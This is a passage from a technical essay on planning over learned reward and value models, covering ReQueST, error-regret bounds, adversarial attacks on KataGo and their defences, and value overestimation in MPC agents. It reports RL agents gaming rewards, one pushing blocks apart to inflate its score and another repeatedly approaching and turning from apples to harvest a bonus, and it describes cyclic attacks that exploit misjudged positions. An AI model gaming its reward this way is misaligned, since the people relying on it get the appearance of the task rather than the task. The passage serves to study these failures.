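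Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and the researchers trained a world model on the recordings to predict video frames. Contractors then watched clips generated by the world model and drew a curve for each, showing how well the agent was doing, from −1 near the edge to 1 beside an apple. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour, and another 200 showed behaviour that the current reward model rated very high or very low. Drawing the curves took only 10 hours.

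The finished agent imagined 128 random plans of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one and planned again. On average it ate two of the three apples. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes. A model-free agent trained on the true rewards ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors while they were recording.

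The contractors had to score impossible states, because the world model sometimes made apples flicker in and out of view or turned the whole scene into a jumble of colours. Their instructions were to draw 0 if they couldn't tell what was happening, and to treat a partly visible apple as absent if in doubt. These rules are sensible for someone who has only the picture to go on, but in Shooter a similar rule would give the malformed explosion 0, repeating the perfect function's failure. Talvitie's procedure can find the score of 20 because it uses the result of the same actions in the real game, which a person watching an imagined clip doesn't have.

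Another version of the arena tested tampering. A model-free agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, which stood on the way to the apples. The agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and it barely ate any apples. It needed no planning to do this, since the training rewards reinforced the pushing directly. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task. Moving the blocks didn't change its evaluator, which came from the contractors' curves and gave low scores near the blocks.

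That evaluator's curves rewarded being near an apple, so the best plan would have been to stand beside one forever. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. But the agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, and it could then look back and do it again. With their discount, the reward model's scores could total at most about 63 over a 100-step plan, so an early bonus outweighed almost anything else in the plan.

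### Doubts about the reward and doubts about the world

An imagined state can have an unreliable score because the reward model lacks data about it, or because the world model has produced something that can't happen. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats these two cases differently. Its method, Sim-OPRL, uses recorded data, without new trials in the real environment. It simulates pairs of trajectories in a learned world model and asks a person which is better. When choosing what to simulate, it is optimistic about uncertain rewards, so it seeks them out, and pessimistic about uncertain transitions, so it avoids situations where the world model has little data. This makes the person's answers more likely to concern situations that could occur. The planner must later be equally cautious about transitions, or it may reach malformed states that the questions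 didn't cover.

A robot can also correct its models by collecting data in real states where their predictions are uncertain. *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (Schneider, Belousov et al., 2022) describes an MPC agent that pushes a ball up a tilted table towards a target it has to discover. Its planner seeks out uncertain states by maximising predicted reward plus β times the expected information gain about its world model and reward model. This approach is suitable only where mistakes do little harm. One of the simulated tables has holes that trap the ball permanently.

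### When low training error is enough

Developers usually check a reward model by its average error on data like its training data, which can miss failures in other environments. In a grid-world example from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward model fitted to an expert's moves closely matched the true reward in its training environment, although it was computing something different. In a changed environment, an agent following the model would have gone to an object that destroys the goal and earned a true return of 0.

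*The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, calls this an error-regret mismatch. They prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, meaning a return close to the best achievable. But for any fixed error above zero, the optimised policy can still do badly under some data distributions.

A short calculation shows what the guarantee depends on. Let J_R(π) be the discounted return of policy π under the true reward R, and J_R̂(π) its return under the reward model R̂. Let π* be the best policy for R and π̂ the best policy for R̂. Then the regret is

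J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) = [J_R(π*) − J_R̂(π*)] + [J_R̂(π*) − J_R̂(π̂)] + [J_R̂(π̂) − J_R(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy for R̂. So the regret is at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the policy it produces. Suppose the model's average error on the data is ε. If π* visits no situation more than C* times as often as the data do, and π̂ visits none more than Ĉ times as often, then

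regret ≤ (C* + Ĉ) · ε / (1 − γ)

A low ε is therefore enough if the data cover the situations that both policies visit. Data on good behaviour alone aren't enough, because the optimised policy may go elsewhere, and choosing among plans favours situations that the model overrates.

Suppose that one in 1,000 training observations in the corridor came from position 10, and that the reward model's estimate was 30 too high there and exact in the rest of the data. Its average error on the data would be only 0.03. A planner that settles at position 10 is there at every step, 1,000 times as often as in the data, so it overestimates its reward by 30 per step and earns 25 less per step than it would at position 5.

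If developers can't predict where the optimised policy will go, they need data on every situation it could reach. If each situation makes up at least a share p of the data, both ratios are at most 1/p and the regret is at most 2ε/((1 − γ)p). With a million equally common situations and γ = 0.9, keeping the regret below 1 this way requires an average error below 5 × 10⁻⁸. This is a worst-case figure. An error causes no regret where the model still picks the best action, as *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes in a proof about single choices.

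Training the evaluator on the states where the planner will use it is an easier way to control Ĉ. In Talvitie's procedure, half of the training rollouts start in situations that the current planner reaches, and each round replaces the planner and gathers new data. Its guarantee requires low error on imagined states and an exploration policy that covers the situations some good policy reaches, but no separate assumption about where the planner will go. ReQueST's questions about cases with high predicted reward serve the same purpose, but without a comparable proof.

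Developers can also make the policy less sensitive to its scores. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound on regret that requires coverage only of the situations the optimal policy encounters. But its policy chooses actions at random, favoring higher values, and the bound also assumes that the optimal policy gives every action some minimum probability. Lowering the temperature makes the choices less random and increases the regret the bound permits. At zero temperature, the agent always takes the top-scoring action, as most of the planners in these examples do, and the bound no longer limits regret.

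The relevant error is hard to measure. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that a reward model can work for the policy trained alongside it and still fail to train a new policy from scratch. They recommend testing reward models by training new policies on them. Rahtz and colleagues found that their reward model's error on held-out clips poorly predicted the agent's performance, partly because the clips did not represent the states the agent went on to visit. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running the agent in the arena and counting apples, an option they acknowledge isn't available in the real world.

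## Go programs: search over a learned value model

The planner in Shooter failed because its world model produced screens that could never appear in the game. Go programs avoid that problem by applying the rules of Go, which determine exactly what follows from each move, so they generate only positions that could occur. However, a program can't follow every line of play to the end, so it stops early and scores most positions with a value model.

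In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 × 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins. The true reward is the result of the game.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, has a neural network with two outputs. For any position, the policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates who will win. KataGo, an open-source Go program, has the same basic design. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe the search that such programs use, called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of positions, starting from the current board, and repeats four steps:

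1. Walk down the tree. The program picks each move by much the same rule as MuZero, adding a bonus for moves that the policy output favours to each move's average score. On the opponent's turn, it subtracts the bonus and picks the lowest total.
2. Add a position. When the walk leaves the existing tree, the program adds the position it has reached.
3. Score it. If the game is over there, the score is the true result. Otherwise, it is the value output's estimate.
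4. Average the score back up. The new score enters the average of every position on the path.

Each repetition is called a visit. When the budget of visits runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training, it instead picks a move at random, favouring moves with more visits.

The policy probabilities and the scores of unfinished games are learned, and only finished games have true scores. If a fraction f of the positions below a move are finished games, the error in that move's average score is (1 − f) times the network's average error on the unfinished ones. For most of a game, f is close to 0, so the choice of move depends almost entirely on learned scores.

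Actual game results affect those scores through training. The program plays against itself, the value output learns to predict the winner, and the policy output learns to favor the same moves as the search.

AlphaZero therefore combines two of the corridor planners. Changing its value network would change its moves immediately, as with the planner with a learned reward model. Changing the rule for who wins after training would also affect its moves, but only where the search reaches finished games, so it would play the last few moves by the new rule and the opening by the old one.

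### How much strength the search adds

Go players and programs have Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in favour of the stronger player. Wang and colleagues quote a rating of 3,055 for the network of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, playing without search. An earlier program that beat a professional player had a similar rating of 3,144. Wang and colleagues also quote about 4,500 for AlphaGo Zero playing with search after three days of training, but the ratings with and without search may refer to different networks.

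KataGo allows a cleaner comparison, because Wang and colleagues estimate the rating of one network at several search budgets. Without search, the network rates about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. Searching with eight visits per move adds about 325 points to that rating. Searching with 512 visits adds about 1,762, bringing it to 4,500, over 600 points above the best human player at the time. Taken literally, that gap means the network without search would win about one game in 25,000 against the same network with 512 visits.

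These estimates assume that playing strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats a stronger opponent would also beat a weaker one. The attacks on KataGo show that this assumption can fail badly.

### Luring KataGo into unfamiliar positions

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not access its weights. Like KataGo, it used tree search, but it predicted KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy output. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, first against weak versions without search and later against stronger ones with more visits. This training amounts to a search for positions that KataGo misjudges.

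The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. In a sample of 250 games, after KataGo's last move, its value output gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning, but it won only 1.2% of them. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's value output was almost exactly right about these games, so a network can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network misjudges them because they hardly resemble those in the games it played against itself.

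A small amount of search largely stopped this attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search as well as its policy won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. With 32 visits, KataGo no longer lost to this attack, probably because two passes end the game, so even a small search tree contains the true result of passing.

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained another adversary against the patched program. It found a different weakness, the cyclic attack:

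- The adversary places a small group of stones that looks certain to be captured.
- KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones.
- The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move that even someone with only a few months' experience might find, such as capturing the stones inside it. Yet its value output typically gives it over a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured.

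The cyclic adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures are based on 50 games each and could be off by more than ten percentage points. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is a poor Go player. It ranked at about novice level on a public server, and an amateur on the research team beat it. It beat KataGo after training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and fewer than 2% as many games.

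Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

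### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some of its training games from cyclic positions, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second defence, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in alternation, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This tested whether the weakness comes from convolutional networks, which process the board through small local windows and may fail to judge large rings.

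All three defended programs often lost to new cyclic attacks. The table shows how often an adversary beat the network it was trained against, except in the first row, where KataGo had no defence.

| Network | Defence | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at the highest budget tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, mid-2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Five months of training on cyclic positions | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
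| KataGo, December 2023 | One year of the same training | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, plus positions from two newer attacks | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated training against new adversaries | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Different network design | Not reported | 78% at 65,536 |

The rows show that none of the defences made cyclic attacks rare. They don't measure exactly how much each defence helped, because the adversaries had different amounts of training.

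Retraining works well against an attack that stays fixed. One adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. After KataGo's developer added that adversary's positions to the training data, it won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network. Another adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits by using a new trick to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. It then won none of 200 games against the retrained network. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo's network. This produced the adversary that won 75% of games against the May 2024 version.

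By the end of each round of the nine-round defence, KataGo with 256 visits beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time and also resisted the earlier ones. But the next adversary found another cyclic variant, with a slightly different shape inside the ring. A person would find these differences minor and each variant equally easy to defend against. KataGo's network apparently learned particular shapes rather than a general way of judging rings.

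The defence also had drawbacks. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, and the final network lost 66% of its games to the original one when both had 4,096 visits. However, the defence made some attacks harder. A new adversary trained separately against the final network won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suspect self-play, in which a program faces only an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, the training games contain little evidence that rings can be captured. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

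The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues targeted dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo's developer began releasing that month, so their win rates may not apply to current versions.

### Is the value model to blame?

Without search, KataGo takes its move from the policy output and doesn't consult the value output. Playing this way, it lost every game to the cyclic adversary. When it consulted the value output in a search of ten million visits, it lost 72% of games. Search over the learned scores therefore made KataGo somewhat less vulnerable, and Wang and colleagues' results don't show that consulting a value model caused the vulnerability.

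The win rates alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The adversary models KataGo as playing without search, so it predicts KataGo's moves less accurately as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also make fewer rings when it searches, without judging them any better. To rule out these explanations, a Go expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to save a game it went on to lose. KataGo found a winning move in none of them with 1,600 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000, so more search improved its choices in the same positions.

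More search didn't help KataGo enough against a better adversary. After training against KataGo set to use more visits, the adversary set deeper traps. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

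The value output is probably still part of the problem. If it scores every option at about 0.99, the scores don't distinguish the move that saves the ring from the others. The policy output's bonus then largely determines which moves get visits, and it doesn't favour the saving move either. Search helps only once it reaches positions that the value output correctly scores as losses.

The policy without search isn't an independent comparison either, because it learned to copy searches that used the value output and can therefore learn that output's errors. Hamrick and colleagues measured how much search contributes to training in MuZero. Across eight tasks, a version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7% of full MuZero's performance. Using deeper search only to improve the training targets, not to choose actions, raised this to 68.5%.

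A cleaner test would keep KataGo's policy output fixed and replace only its value output with one that judges rings correctly. If a modest search then saved the rings, the old value output would be responsible for those losses. If the search still missed the saving moves, the policy output would be guiding it away from them. The win rates can't separate these explanations because retraining the network changes both outputs.

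Unlike in best-of-N, the opponent does much of the searching for positions that KataGo overrates, and steers the game towards them.

### What is such a program optimising?

Turner claims that reward need not become a trained agent's goal. AlphaZero became a test case in the dispute over this claim because it plans and has a simple, well-defined reward. Turner argues that the program as a whole does not directly optimise reward, because its search depends on a learned evaluator, which could track winning, capturing pieces or something stranger that correlated with reward in training. He accepts that reward would be the target if most of the program's optimisation came from searching over the true reward.

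One critic replies that the network is just a cache for the search. If the search expands the tree far enough, every line ends in a finished game with a true result, so the evaluator's errors no longer affect the choice of move. The critic adds that tree-search programs give up pieces or territory when this makes a win more certain, which a program that valued captures for their own sake would not do. The critic also considers the attacks on KataGo irrelevant, because model-free agents tend to be even more vulnerable.

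Another participant says the program plans towards its learned value function, and that the true reward comes into its planning only when the game is nearly over. The participant doubts that the value function and the true reward would converge in a highly capable AI system acting in the wider world. Such a system would face a changing environment and far more actions than it could try, some of them irreversible.

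In a finite game with exact rules, the critic is right about what happens with unlimited visits. The bonus for an untried move grows each time the search visits the position before it, so the search eventually tries every move to which the policy gives a non-zero probability. The search counts each unfinished position's learned score once but counts a finished game's true result every time it returns to that ending, so the true results eventually dominate the averages. This holds only if the simulator is exact, the search can reach endings, and it makes enough visits.

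KataGo can simulate moves exactly because it applies the rules of Go. Its search can reach the end of some games, and the attack that got KataGo to pass too early failed once it had enough visits to search to the end of the game. In a cyclic game, the search may only need to reach a position where the capture is so close that the value output correctly predicts the loss.

The third condition fails at realistic budgets. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the bonus has a weight of 1. The policy gives a good move a probability of 0.001, and before anyone tries it, the search scores it 0.1 below the current favourite. After S visits to the position, the bonus for the untried move is 0.001 · √S, so the search first tries it when

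0.001 · √S ≥ 0.1

which takes about 10,000 visits. One visit may reveal little. Suppose a second overlooked move must follow before the first pays off, and the opponent's reply in between is obvious. The position after the first move then needs about 10,000 visits of its own. By then the rule divides the first move's bonus by about 10,000, so while that move still looks worse by 0.1, it gets that many visits only when

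S ≥ (0.1 × 10,000 / 0.001)² = 10¹²

Finding two overlooked moves therefore takes a trillion visits. This example doesn't use KataGo's real settings or model a particular game, but it shows how a search guaranteed to find the right move eventually can still miss it after a billion visits.

More training might also bring the learned scores closer to true results. The defences against the cyclic attack did this for the positions they covered, but new adversaries kept finding others where the scores were wrong. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far more than any program can visit. The rules of Go are fixed and a program can always start another game, so changing conditions and irreversible actions, two of the reasons for doubting convergence in the wider world, don't apply. KataGo's scores still failed to converge across all the positions an opponent could reach.

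At real search budgets, the program is therefore best described as planning towards its learned value estimates, corrected by true results where the search reaches them. The critic's example of sacrificed pieces counts against one of Turner's suggestions, since it indicates that the value output tracks winning rather than captures. The cyclic games fit this too, because the estimate collapses once even a short search can show that the capture is unavoidable. KataGo misjudges who is winning, but it doesn't appear to be pursuing a different goal the way the CoinRun agent did.

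The critic is also partly right about model-free agents, since KataGo did worse without search. This supports the claim that planning reduces errors, but not that it removes them.

### When the simulator is learned too

MuZero removes the first condition because it searches in a learned world model with learned rewards. Unlimited search would therefore find the best plan according to that model, but that plan may not earn the most true reward.

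The earlier evidence that MuZero's model is less accurate for unfamiliar behaviour doesn't establish how much this affects planning. He and colleagues tested this by replacing the value network with random rollouts, so that the search depended more directly on the world model. They ran the search with and without the learned policy's guidance and compared the learned model with the true simulator.

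Without the policy's guidance, search in the learned model failed completely in a lunar-landing simulation and the Atari game Breakout. It worked to some extent in the third task, balancing a pole on a cart, but far less well than search in the true simulator. In the lunar-landing and pole-balancing tasks, running more simulations quickly closed the gap between guided and unguided planning when the search used the true simulator, but not when it used the learned model.

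Planning in the learned model with the policy's guidance beat the policy alone in the two control tasks, given enough simulations. The improvement was small compared with the improvement from planning in the true simulator. In Breakout, guided planning got better with more simulations but never beat the policy alone.

He and colleagues also used models from early in training to predict the returns of policies the same agent learned later, and in the two control tasks the errors were large. If a model doesn't predict higher returns for a better policy, searching it more deeply won't help the agent find that policy. This is another problem for the wash-out argument, because the errors are in the imagined outcomes themselves and extending the search adds more of them. Even for the agent's own behaviour, the prediction errors grew as the imagined lines got longer.

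These experiments didn't include Go, where MuZero has matched AlphaZero's superhuman play. A learned simulator can therefore support very strong play, at least when a well-trained policy keeps the search near familiar moves. The cyclic adversary beat KataGo by leading it into unfamiliar positions, where a MuZero-style program's simulator might be wrong as well as its value estimates.

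## Adding planning to the same control agent

KataGo trained with search from the start, so its results don't show what happens when developers add planning to an agent built to act without it. Chang, Henaff and colleagues came close to testing this in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They added a planning method, model predictive control (MPC), to MR.Q, which normally acts from its policy, and removed it from TD-MPC2, a similar agent that normally plans. Both agents control simulated robots by choosing a number for every motor at each step.

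Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) introduced MR.Q in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. MR.Q learns to predict the next state and the reward only to get a useful internal encoding of states. Its policy and value model both use this encoding, but the policy alone chooses actions. The agent in *TD-MPC2* (2023) has much the same parts, but it uses its predictions as a world model to plan before every action. Adding model predictive control (MPC) to MR.Q therefore means that its value model, previously used only in training, also helps choose actions by evaluating possible plans.

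### Three imagined steps and a value estimate

Chang and colleagues gave both agents the same planner, which works like this before each action:

1. It generates 512 plans of three actions each. The policy supplies 24 of them, and the rest are random variations on the previous plan.
2. It runs every plan through the world model and scores it.
3. It keeps the 64 best plans and computes the mean and spread of their actions, giving more weight to higher scores.
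4. It draws new random plans from that mean and spread, then scores and selects again, for six rounds in all.

The agent picks one of the 64 surviving plans at random, favouring high scores, carries out its first action and plans again. The score of a plan τ is

V(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ R̂(zₜ, aₜ) + γᴺ Q(z_N, π(z_N))

where the sum runs from t = 0 to N − 1 and N = 3. Here z₀ is the encoding of the present state, the later z's are imagined states, R̂ is the reward model and Q is the value model. π(z_N) is the action the policy would take where the plan ends. Without the last term, as *TD-MPC2* explains, the agent would find only the best actions for the next few steps.

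The last term usually makes up most of the score. With γ = 0.99, a robot that earns 1 point per step forever has a discounted total of 100. The three predicted rewards supply about 3 of those points and the value model about 97, so a 4% error in the value model's output is larger than the three rewards combined.

### What planning did to the results

The researchers trained each agent for a million steps, with ten random seeds, on tasks from three collections. Gym has five tasks in which simulated bodies learn to run or hop. DeepMind Control has 28 tasks, from balancing a pole to making a dog trot. HumanoidBench has tasks for a humanoid robot, such as walking and climbing stairs, in versions with and without dexterous hands. On Gym, a score of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches TD3, an older model-free agent. Scores on the other two collections are average returns divided by 1,000.

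| Agent | Plans when acting? | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with MPC | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

Planning cut MR.Q's average Gym score by more than half. Its score on the two-legged Walker2d fell from 6,039 to 169, and only the four-legged Ant score improved, by a small amount. On Control, its score on a task where a humanoid has to stand up fell from 868 to 111.

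The humanoid with hands, by contrast, scored higher with planning. Its score rose from 44 to 272 for running and from 454 to 761 for standing. Chang and colleagues don't explain this gain, but they found that a planner's choices vary more over training than a policy's. Planning may therefore have helped by making the agent try more things on tasks that MR.Q had barely begun to learn.

TD-MPC2 shows a different pattern. The researchers compared it with and without MPC on 12 Control tasks, and planning helped in 11, though the gain in one was negligible. On Gym, planning hurt in four of five tasks.

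### The world model doesn't explain it

Planning hurt MR.Q in 16 of 17 tasks, even though its predictions of the next three states had lower error than TD-MPC2's in 13 of the 17. Chang and colleagues compared these errors because poor planning is usually blamed on small errors in the world model that compound from step to step. They also measured the gap between the planner's score for a course of action and the return that followed. When the humanoid had to stand up, the gap was 4 points for MR.Q, which lost 757 points from planning, and 41 points for TD-MPC2, which gained 234.

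These averages don't completely rule out the world model as the source of the problem. They cover only states and actions along the trained agent's own path, whereas the planner compares hundreds of plans that it never carries out and favours those the models overestimate. But the agent with less accurate predictions gained more from planning, which suggests that inaccurate predictions were not the main problem.

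The agents also differ in how they train their value models, which may matter. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) explain in *EfficientTDMPC* that TD-MPC agents train their reward and value models on imagined states paired with real results, much as Talvitie did in Shooter. These models can therefore learn to compensate for the world model's mistakes. MR.Q trains its value model separately, on encodings of real states. Chang and colleagues didn't test whether this contributes to the difference in results.

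They also prove that search can fail when both the world model and the value model are perfect. In their example, one action out of A leads forward along a chain, and any other leads to a dead end for good. If a planner tries m random plans of n steps, the chance that at least one stays on the chain is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 plans, this probability is 63% for three-step plans and one in ten million for ten-step plans. An agent that took the action with the highest value at each step would never leave the chain. The result helps explain why planners look only a few steps ahead, but it doesn't explain MR.Q's losses, because its planner looked three steps ahead and took some of its plans from the policy.

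### Scores for actions the agent doesn't take

Chang and colleagues' explanation concerns the way the value model learns. Both agents train it towards the target

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

When action a leads from s to s′ with reward r, the target assumes that the agent will next take the policy's action π(s′). This is roughly true when MR.Q acts from its policy. With MPC, the planner chooses the next action, so the agent may never take π(s′).

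Suppose the policy's action at s′ is worth 50 but the value model gives it 100. That error also inflates the estimated value of every action leading to s′. An agent acting from the policy takes the action and receives less reward than predicted, and training lowers the score. A planning agent may find within its three imagined steps that the action goes badly and choose another. This is the better choice, but the training data then contain no example of the policy's action, so training doesn't correct the score. Training also moves the policy towards high-scoring actions, so it is likely to settle on overrated ones. The score is a guess even though the state is familiar, because the action is unfamiliar.

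The planner depends on these guesses because the last term of its formula is the estimated value of the policy's action in the plan's final state. It can head for a state because the value model overrates an action there, then replan on the way and never take that action.

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already described this mismatch in TD-MPC2. In its toy example, an agent that looks one step ahead moves through six states, including two end points. The value model overrates the worse end point. When the agent starts on the left, it sees a nearby reward of 10 and correctly takes it every time, so it never visits the overrated end point. When it starts on the right, the uncorrected score leads it to that end point. An agent that followed the value model without looking ahead would have gone there at once and corrected the error.

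They also compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopping robot with 4 controls, 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61. On the harder tasks, the estimates didn't approach the true values during training.

Chang and colleagues measured the error against the reward the agents received while planning. Adding MPC to MR.Q produced overestimation in nearly every task. The overestimation was smallest in Ant, the only task where planning helped. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its error remained high in exactly the five tasks where planning hurt its performance.

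This correlation partly reflects how the error was measured. The error is a percentage of the true return, so an agent that fails for any reason will appear to overestimate greatly. When a Walker2d agent earns 169 points, almost any estimate looks far too high. A stronger test is to change the evaluator and see whether performance recovers.

### Theory and the value model's errors

A bound that Lin and colleagues adopt from earlier work suggests that planning should make an agent less sensitive to bad values. If the world model and the search are exact, and ξ is the value model's largest error relative to the best achievable value, planning H steps ahead loses at most

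2γᴴξ / (1 − γᴴ)

compared with the best policy. For γ = 0.99, this is 198ξ when H = 1 and about 65ξ when H = 3. For the same value model, looking three steps ahead therefore cuts the worst-case loss by two thirds. Planning can still do harm overall if it makes ξ larger during training.

Lin and colleagues offer a theorem to show that the performance gap between the planner and the policy grows during training, but the theorem only gives an upper limit on the gap, in terms of the gap one training round earlier. With γ = 0.99 and H = 3, that limit grows at least 66-fold each round, so it soon exceeds any possible gap. The theorem therefore allows the gap to grow but doesn't show that it will, and the measurements are better evidence.

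### A cleaner test with a frozen value model

Adding MPC to MR.Q makes the agent consult scores when it acts, but it also changes the training data, because the planner's actions produce the states and rewards the agent learns from. The drop from 1.46 to 0.67 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of consulting scores. To measure that effect separately, researchers could freeze a trained MR.Q and switch the planner on only for the test.

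In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added planning to copies of Rainbow, a Q-learner, that were already trained on Atari games. They stopped all learning and added tree search in an exact copy of each game's simulator. Like any Q-learner, Rainbow already consults its value model when it acts. The search applies the same value model to states one or more moves ahead, so the main change is in which states the agent scores.

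In many games, adding search made the agent play worse, sometimes no better than random, and the drop was largest when the search looked only one move ahead. In one Breakout position, the ball is falling and the paddle should move left. From the current screen, the value model scores "left" highest. But when the search simulates each move and the model scores the resulting screens, the one after "left" scores lowest, so the agent moves right. That low score is reasonable because the agent is about to lose the ball. The other screens score too high because the trained agent rarely made those moves and has seen little of what follows them. One-move search agreed with the original agent in only 18% of Breakout states and 2% of Frostbite states.

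This is direct evidence that consulting a value model on unfamiliar states can hurt an agent even when its training data stay the same and its simulator is exact. It doesn't show how much of MR.Q's drop comes from this effect.

Hallak and colleagues' remedy handicaps the branches that the value model knows less well. Suppose its scores have noise of size σₒ on the branch that begins with the trained agent's own choice, and larger noise σₑ on the others. Selection error inflates the best score among the noisier branches more. With A actions and a search d moves deep, their extra advantage is about

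√(2 ln A) · (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d − 1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2

and the method subtracts this amount, discounted by γᵈ, from their scores. In Frostbite, which has 18 actions, with d = 2 and σₒ = 1, the handicap before discounting is about 1.0 if σₑ is also 1, but 3.9 if σₑ is 2. The program estimates the noise from how much an action's score changes after one simulated move.

With this correction, searching four moves ahead more than doubled Rainbow's score in several games. The researchers tuned the size of the correction, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

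### The lowest of ten scores

Chang and colleagues correct the value model's scores instead. Their agent, MRS.Q, is MR.Q with MPC and ten value models, and it always uses the lowest of their scores. The training target becomes

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

and the planner uses the same minimum for the last term of its formula. If the ten models' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the lowest score is on average 1.54σ below their mean. Where the models agree, the penalty is close to zero, and where they disagree, as they often do about untried actions, it is large. MR.Q already used the lower of two scores in its training targets, which under the same assumptions gives a penalty of only 0.56σ.

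MRS.Q scored 1.54 on Gym, 0.81 on Control, and 0.59 and 0.58 on HumanoidBench without and with hands. The researchers then undid parts of the remedy, using five seeds:

| Version of MRS.Q | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Two value models instead of ten | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Minimum in training, mean in planning | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

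The last row is the most informative about action choice, since it changes only how the planner scores its plans. (The paper's summary gives the resulting Gym loss as 0.33, but its scores for the individual tasks imply 0.72.) Training with the minimum was evidently not enough on Gym or with hands, and the planner needed cautious scores too. The comparison doesn't fully isolate action choice, though, because the planner also acts during training, so changing its scores changes the training data.

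The larger ensemble helped less on Control. With two value models, the same number as MR.Q, MRS.Q still scored 0.77, against 0.65 for MR.Q with MPC. Most of the recovery must have come from the other changes, which included a more stable encoding of states and no added exploration noise. Chang and colleagues suggest that the minimum matters less on Control because its rewards are smoother and episodes don't end early when a robot falls.

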